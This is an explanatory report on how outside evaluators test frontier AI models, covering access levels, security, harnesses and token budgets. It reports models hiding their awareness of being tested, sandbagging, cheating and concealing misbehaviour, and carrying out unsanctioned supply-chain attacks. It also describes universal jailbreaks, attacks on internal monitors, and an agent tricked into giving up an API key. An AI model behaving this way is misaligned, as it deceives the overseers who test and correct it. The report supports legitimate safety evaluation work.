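# Third-party AI safety evaluations: how outside evaluators test frontier models, interpret the results and report them to decision-makers

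## What third-party evaluation is and who carries it out

Third-party evaluation is the testing of advanced AI models, and of the companies that build them, by people outside those companies. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms carry it out. They give a model tasks, try to bypass its safeguards and sometimes read the developer's internal documents. They report to the developer, a government or the public. The practice is only a few years old. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a Harvard survey of work published between March 2023 and August 2026, counts 449 reports with 1,120 findings.

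### Why outsiders test the models

A developer tests its own models first, and it usually has more staff, more computing power and better knowledge of the system than any outsider, but it also makes its money from releasing those models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that compete on capability and speed while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and internal safety teams that face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Even a team under no such pressure can persuade itself of a convenient conclusion. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outside testers.

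Governments have their own reason to want independent testing. Without it, a minister who wants to know whether a new model could help someone write malware or grow a dangerous virus must rely on the developer's word. Much of the evidence is confidential, often legitimately, and it takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues note that most governments find it hard to hire and keep such experts. Governments can also help developers, since a security agency may have classified knowledge about weapons that a developer needs for a sensible test.

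Outside evaluators have interests of their own, partly because they depend on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side." Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control who tests, what they test, who pays and what the public hears. This is a good reason to read third-party findings with care, but not to rely on developers' own findings instead, since developers have a stronger conflict of interest. Outside testing has also caught safety issues that developers then fixed, and Brundage and colleagues cite examples that the British and American government institutes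 found before release.

### Evaluation, assessment and audit

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion. An evaluation is a particular test or measurement of an AI system. An assessment is a wider judgement about risk that draws on evaluations, documents, interviews and incidents. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, with agreed access and duties to report.

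Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, can illustrate evaluations, assessments and audits. In September 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published an evaluation of how much Claude Opus 5.5 could do autonomously. A year earlier, Anthropic had argued that two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the argument, including an unredacted one, along with other materials, and METR (2025) reviewed whether it held up. This was an assessment because the reviewers had to judge a chain of reasoning, which can't be done with a single score. An audit of Anthropic would check whether the company had done what a fixed text, such as its own published safety framework, requires. Illinois will require large developers to undergo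 a yearly audit of roughly this sort beginning in 2028.

Some people define these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for all such work, and they count METR's sabotage review among the first audits, at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. The label matters less than whether there was a standard, whether the outsiders could insist on seeing the evidence, and whether they had to report what they found.

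An outsider can also examine a developer's tests without running any. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of frontier developers, calls this confirmation and separates it from work in which outsiders apply their own methods. OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. A malicious actor could potentially retrain it to give serious help with biological or cyber attacks. Testing this required training runs on a scale that few groups outside the big laboratories can manage, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method. The exchange lasted several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had declined the others.

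### The 2023 pilots

In early 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. This was the field's first well-known third-party evaluation, and many people took it for an audit. The team, which later became independent under the name METR, wanted to know whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, an ability that *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls autonomous replication and adaptation. For that paper the researchers built agents by connecting GPT-4 and Claude to tools that let them act on a computer. They gave the agents 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

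In Asterisk's interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the team's leader, Beth Barnes, describes a threshold the team already had in mind, which is whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. She proposes that, above GPT-4's level, developers scale a model up only if careful evaluation has found it to be below that threshold or they can offer some other argument for its safety.

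None of this was binding, and METR later clarified that it should not be regarded as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its reasons follow the definition of an audit quite closely. The team had worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a decision about deployment. The team's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests done on a model at release, that a reliable judgement would need the final model and fine-tuning by the testers themselves.

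### What a test can support

Third-party evaluators often test what a model can do. In 2026, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated cyber-attacks and found that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations.

Other tests examine the safeguards meant to prevent misuse of a capable model: refusal training, filters, monitors and account controls. Testers try to defeat these safeguards as an attacker would. In February AISI described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's protections across many requests. The technique works against the best-defended systems. In October AISI examined open biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but fine-tuning might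 undo it.

Evaluations of both capabilities and safeguards give stronger evidence of danger than of safety. A successful attack proves that the model has the capability or that the safeguard can be broken, but a failed one may only mean that the testers lacked time, skill or computing power.

Comparisons between models can be informative even when nobody is sure what the absolute scores mean, as long as evaluators give each model the same tasks and similar effort. AISI found that two open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long a dangerous ability will stay behind a company's account controls.

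Evaluators also test propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software or services that other people's systems rely on, and nobody had told the model to carry them out. Propensity is probably the hardest of these things to measure. The results depend on which situations the testers think to set up, and, as Chan told Axios, models increasingly learn when they are under evaluation, so testers have to guess how the same model would behave outside testing.

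### The main evaluators

AISI perhaps tests the widest range of areas of any single evaluator. In the winter of 2023–24 it began testing models before their release, and by May 2024 it covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards. It has since added persuasion, sabotage of safety research and the monitors that companies run over their own internal AI agents. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect.

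Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and concentrates on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Its agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part in the evaluations. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that it has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

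METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It publicly lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 done in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, done without such a partnership. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it does accept extensive free use of their models. Its recent work goes beyond testing models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies together, any of which could have withdrawn partway through. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and how METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating a break-in by the company's AI agents. Those visits were exceptions,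 as most third-party testers still send queries to a model from outside the company.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. It published a report on OpenAI's o1 model. Irregular tests how well models can hack, and SecureBio measures how much they can help with biology, using tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards.

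Specialist evaluations can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy those flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

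Bigger firms are now entering third-party evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators inside their companies, with privileges like an employee's, and that Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 shows how an engagement usually runs. The two organisations had been in contact since the GPT-4 pilot. OpenAI's outside assessors sign a confidentiality agreement and then get secure access to early versions of the model, along with selected results from the company's own tests. Some also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR tested the version called gpt-5-thinking and estimated its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could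 be expected to complete at a given success rate. It sent OpenAI an interim report on August 1. OpenAI checked the text for confidentiality and accuracy, and on August 7 METR published its report and OpenAI described the work in the GPT-5 system card. The six days between the interim report and publication would have left little time for a finding to stop the release. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that the public version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report, but that none of this affected the conclusions.

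### The decisions that results feed

Outside evaluation results can inform which safeguards a model needs as well as whether it is released. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first asks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety framework requires more protection. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside results can be used at either stage. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks the usual focus on release is already out of date. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn wrote in a post that Axios quoted, since a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal testing. On his view, the results should also govern whether a company uses a model in-house.

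A developer may release a model only to some people, and tests can show whether the restriction works. In October 2026, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, vetting the users of the original tools provides little protection.

Finally, governments have to decide whether to warn, negotiate, restrict or do nothing. Outsiders can't easily tell how the US government plans to make this decision. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

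There is not much public evidence that findings change these decisions. The Belfer Center survey found no specific and proportionate company response that was publicly documented and tied to the finding for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Because the survey counts only documented responses, a developer that fixed a problem without disclosing it would be counted as having done nothing. But nobody outside the company can tell whether an undisclosed fix was made. The survey also found some uptake in government policy for 40 of 211 findings, and binding action in one case.

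## What access evaluators are given

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received from OpenAI the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding harness (the software that gives a model its prompts and tools) and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. Many evaluators receive less. An evaluator's access largely determines which of a developer's safety claims it can test.

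### Queries, safeguards and the chain of thought

Once a model is on sale, anyone can test whether its public safeguards block a particular request, but a refusal hides what the model could have done without them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that limits on customers' queries may also leave too few results for sound statistics. Any danger the evaluator finds at this stage has already reached the public. Access before release lets evaluators find dangers earlier, but refusals can still hide what the model is able to do.

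To test what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version with the safeguards removed. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, or switch off the filters on inputs and outputs. The evaluator can then test the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the model will still lack that ability when someone gets around the filters. But OpenAI (2026) notes that cyber evaluations with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, not how its public models ordinarily behave. To judge the danger from a released model, an evaluator needs both the version without safeguards, to learn what the model can do, and the released version, to learn how hard it is to make the model do it.

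A model's raw chain of thought, which developers often hide from customers or show only in summary, helps to explain its score. An evaluator who can read it may find that the model failed because it misread the task, or that it worked out it was being tested. The evaluator can also test claims about intent, such as a claim that a model gave false information by mistake. But a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, and a developer that trains against bad reasoning may only teach the model to stop writing it. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company refrains from such training, which METR could not have learned from transcripts alone.

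### Fine-tuning and model internals

Safety training may suppress an ability without removing it. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model on their own examples can check for this and better estimate the most the model could do for a determined user. This check matters most for models that users can fine-tune themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that frontier companies have sometimes let outsiders fine-tune models on data the outsiders supplied. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the results show what it could become, not how the released version tends to behave. If fine-tuning doesn't reveal an ability, the model may still have it, because the evaluator's examples may have been inadequate.

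A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it picks one. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can estimate how often a model would do something rare without running the test thousands of times. Deeper access shows the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and its gradients, which show how small changes in the network would change its output. An evaluator can use these to test claims about the model's internal state, such as whether it has recognised a test but not written that down. Evaluators still need tests of behaviour because they can't determine from activations what the model will do next. On openly available models, this kind of access has exposed dangerous abilities that queries missed entirely. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried full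 access to a closed model's internals as of January 2026.

### Facts that only the developer has

Some safety claims depend on facts about how a model was built and trained, which evaluators cannot learn by testing it. In November 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because it saw no risk-critical change in the model's architecture or in what its training rewarded.

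Evaluators also need more than query access to assess risks inside a company. By querying an internal model, they can learn what it is able to do, but not how many copies are at work in the company or whether anyone is watching them. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked the companies how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing.

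An evaluator often has to take the developer's word for these facts. For example, OpenAI has assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A yes-or-no assurance like this is useful but gives the evaluator little to check. One remedy is to test the developer's claims directly from inside the company. METR's *Updates* for October 2026 describe three weeks in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Investigating an incident requires even more access. METR thinks outside investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

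### Access Levels and the EU Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. To make this more concrete, Charnock and colleagues sorted model access into three depths. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read outputs; with grey-box access, they can also see or change some of the model's internals; and with white-box access, they have full access to the internals. The researchers then combined depth of access with information and time to form three Access Levels, and matched each level to a term in the Code. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

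| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safeguards; raw chain of thought; earlier versions from training | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Tool and sampling settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
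| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a large jump in capability where the decision to deploy depends on the results. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today.

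The levels are a useful shorthand, but how well they match the Code is debatable, as Charnock and colleagues accept. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. This definition seems to judge access by its purpose rather than sort it into three levels. The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out a model's strongest performance, and gives fine-tuning as an example method. AL1 doesn't include fine-tuning, so a developer that offered only AL1 for a risky new model might fall short of the Code, even though Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the Code's minimum.

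### Time as a form of access

The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. Evaluators have often had much less time. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and try basic attacks but usually can't design new methods, build a harness to suit the model or repeat tests that broke. Most of these omissions make a model look weaker than it is, so a hurried evaluation tends to reassure people more than it should.

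An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo provided no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time, according to Anthropic's system card, which miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Declining was probably more useful to readers than a rushed opinion, but only because Anthropic published the reason.

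If evaluators get more time, the developer's staff must support them for longer, and the release may slip. The model may also change so much over 20 days that the version evaluators tested differs from the one the company releases. METR avoided part of this problem in its Frontier Risk Report by assessing companies over a fixed four-week window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, that was not tied to any launch.

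Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, because output probabilities give better statistics from fewer runs. Extra time makes up less well for limited access. Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, but they could only send queries. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, is very hard to find through queries alone, however long the testers have.

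### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), starts from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. This is a particular problem for Apollo's work on scheming, because a model that can both deceive and recognise a test may behave well for the evaluators and differently afterwards.

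Apollo's best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the chain of thought of the o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is fairly good evidence that the suspicion itself changed the behaviour, at least in this model. The experiment required rewriting the model's reasoning, which ordinary queries don't allow.

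Reading a model's chain of thought reveals evaluation awareness only when the model writes it down. Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness in the written reasoning. It also used steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs, to weaken the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Certain kinds of misbehaviour then increased somewhat.

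Apollo concludes that evaluators need, at a minimum, access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards and the relevant tools. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, Apollo says external evaluators should get an equivalent. It also wants a general rule that external evaluators get the same kinds of access that internal evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the external evaluators don't need it.

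The parity rule is the most persuasive part of Apollo's case. If a developer needs steering before it trusts its own results, then an outsider without steering is running a test that the developer would consider incomplete. The Code already takes a similar approach. It refers to a single list of resources for internal and external teams, and that list includes activations where appropriate. Other parts of the case are weaker. Apollo expects activations to be harder to suppress through training than written output, which is plausible, but it offers no measurement. Its examples also come from developers studying their own models or working with an evaluator, so they don't show how much an outsider would find alone. Apollo is also in the business of evaluating models, so it stands to gain from wider access.

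### Theft and leaks

Developers have reason to be careful about how much access they give. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Researchers have since used output probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's architecture. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it for a cyberattack, and one who works for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how between them.

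Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to organise such concerns in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with input from 39 experts and support from Google. The paper centres on a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. The rating is high where an attack would be significantly harder without that access, medium where the access helps but isn't the main route, and low where it contributes little.

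Every type of access carries some risk. Query access alone rates high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, because someone can train a copycat model on the answers. Access to a model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Access to change a model, which includes fine-tuning, is the riskiest overall and rates high for four risks, including tampering with the model and using it to cause real-world harm.

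When an evaluator asks for access, a developer can use the matrix to find the risks of that type of access and choose protections against them. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and the ratings are based partly on expert opinion about attacks that may never have happened. The matrix doesn't measure what the evaluator would learn, so somebody still has to judge whether the test is worth the risk.

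One row also combines access to weights with access to activations, and its high rating for theft comes mostly from the danger that someone copies the weights. Apollo asks for activations, which a developer can provide through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might still help an attacker reconstruct parts of a model, but the rating probably overstates the danger of Apollo's proposal.

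Most of the protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend are common in ordinary computer security. Developers should keep sensitive material in secure enclaves (isolated hardware that protects data while a computer is using it) or in environments that block file exports. They should also issue hardware security keys and make credentials expire automatically. Evaluators should have their security checked before they get access, and contracts should require them to destroy data afterwards. The developer is responsible for the technical controls, while both sides share responsibility for most of the procedures and contract terms. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need to become more efficient on very large computations.

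Another recommendation is to log and review evaluators' sessions, which would help detect theft. The logs could also show the developer exactly what the test contains, which would let it train for the test. Under the Code, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluator's express permission. The developer and evaluator would have to agree on what the developer logs and who reads the logs.

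### How METR protects what it sees

An organisation must have suitable information security to qualify as an external evaluator under the Code. METR, which published its own measures in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or see its output. Staff log in with phishing-resistant authentication, mostly from approved devices, and METR has its security tested at least once a year. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's list of easy mistakes includes calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, bets on prediction markets, and telling someone that METR does not have access to a model, which lets them work out by elimination which models it can access.

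Six months later METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March a researcher with no sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login. This left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got one of the agents to hand over its API key, the credential that lets software use a model, by asking for it. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000 on public models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing and produce odd errors. The developer had also donated the credits, so there was no bill and no spending limit.

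In May, a group of hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems, making heavy use of AI agents. At about the same time, METR had mistakenly exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. An independent security researcher found a bug in the tool that gave access to unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive output that should not have been in the database. The hackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or obtained private data. METR had taken the tool offline when it learned of the attack, but put it back a few days later without noticing the problem.

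METR investigated both incidents with a security consultancy, Calif, and believes that nobody reached sensitive information. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of API keys. In March, METR's internal barriers limited the damage because the stolen key gave access only to public models. In May, sensitive data was outside the barrier meant to protect it, and METR was partly lucky. Neither problem came from the deep access that worries developers most, so a developer deciding whether to share activations should probably worry at least as much about where the evaluator keeps its transcripts.

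### Ruling out deliberate underperformance

Suppose a developer claims that a new model is too weak at hacking to need extra safeguards, and an outside evaluator also gets low scores. The evaluator also wants to say that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. This example shows how evaluators can use different kinds of access together.

An evaluator with access only to the finished product can't tell whether a low score reflects limited capability or the product's refusals and filters. Testing a version without safeguards rules out refusals and filters as the cause. The evaluator also needs the developer's own results and methods. If the company's staff got much higher scores from the same model, either the evaluator's test harness is poor or the model behaved differently for the two teams.

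Next the evaluator reads the raw chain of thought for signs that the model planned to fail. A clear plan to fail would be strong evidence of sandbagging. Finding no plan is much weaker evidence that the model didn't have one, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was often aware of things it didn't write down.

Fine-tuning can get around this problem. The evaluator trains the model briefly on a small set of solved hacking tasks. If the score rises by more than so little practice could teach, the model probably had the ability all along. With access to steering, the evaluator can also weaken the signals linked to evaluation awareness and rerun the tasks to see whether the score rises. With access to activations, the evaluator can search more directly for signs that the model is holding back. Any of these methods can fail to detect a model that is holding back, and steering may harm performance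 enough to hide a rise, so the evaluator would want similar results from several of them. Building and checking these methods for a new model could easily take more than a week.

Even then, the evaluator would need to know how the developer trained the model. METR raised this problem in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort in OpenAI having caught this behaviour. A later model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR concluded that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Its list of what OpenAI provided for Sol doesn't include access to fine-tuning or activations, and METR did not claim that the model had shown its full ability.

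## How capability and safeguard tests are run

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could attack a company's network without human help. Evaluators design tasks that test for this ability and have a definite end, and find out how hard those tasks are for people. They then give the model tools and a budget, run it many times, and estimate from the results what it can probably do. Their choices in this process can change the estimate by more than the difference between one model and its successor.

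### Tasks and human baselines

AISI tests for this threat with a suite of narrow tasks and with cyber ranges. The narrow tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each one tests a skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model must link many such steps. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

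Even a range is easier to attack than a real company's network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the networks in its ranges are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access a real attacker would first have to gain. A model that finishes a range can plan and carry out a long attack, but it might still fail against a company with a competent security team, so AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

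Evaluators measure how hard a task is by timing skilled people doing it. AISI has done this for over a third of its narrow tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. METR's larger effort, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

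These times are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of individual attempts within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since giving up after six hours is some evidence that a task takes longer than that.

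Long tasks are the most expensive to time and the most important for testing new models. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

### The harness and elicitation

A language model only produces text. To let it attack a network, evaluators need a harness that runs the commands it writes, feeds back the results and keeps a record of events. If the record grows too long for the model to read, the model may lose track of a password it found hours earlier and fail for that reason alone. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the older parts of the record with a summary. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges with compaction than without it.

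To elicit a model's strongest performance, evaluators choose a good harness, adjust the instructions and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks and then measures the model on a separate, larger set. A harness tuned on the same tasks used for the score might suit those tasks and little else.

Poor elicitation and short testing periods usually make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI therefore recommends using the strongest credible setup when testing a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It recommends a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses for comparing models, even though these may suit some models better than others.

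METR compared two harnesses when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. On its old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes under Inspect. On the new tasks, each of the three models METR tried scored about the same under both. Changing the harness can therefore affect scores a great deal or hardly at all, and evaluators can't know which without testing it.

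### How the token budget changes the result

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget limits how many tokens a model can use on a task, and therefore how much computing it can do. Evaluators set these budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until recently, the budgets seldom affected the results much, because models tended to get stuck long before they used up their tokens.

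When AISI raised the token budget on its cyber range from 10 million to 100 million, the models' performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, the highest budget AISI tried, so that result is only a lower bound on what the models could do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, helps explain this result. On both AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are usually the ones that matter most for safety. None of the models AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

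The token budget affects both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving. AISI estimates that the best models can complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability at 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the trend for models released over the previous year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

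AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its long-running trend, both to keep results comparable over time and because the newest models succeed so often without the cap that it can't calculate a horizon for them. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, but results for larger budgets are a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

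More tokens don't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far larger token budgets than usual on five sets of tasks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct, and five times without that feedback.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget tried | Average gain in points |
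|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

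Gains on the two software tests may have been small because the usual budgets were already generous. That explanation does not fit HealthBench, where the usual budget is tiny and a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

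McFadyen and colleagues also gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right. When the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right, counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but much less so for a novice asking about biology, who may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

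OpenAI recommends that evaluators also report the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $500 and one in ten works, a success costs $5,000 on average. Many criminals could afford $5,000, even though a 10% success rate may sound reassuring.

### Repeated runs, clusters and graders

A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators run each task repeatedly. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and from about 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. Both models can complete the task, but ten attempts each are too few to show which is better at it.

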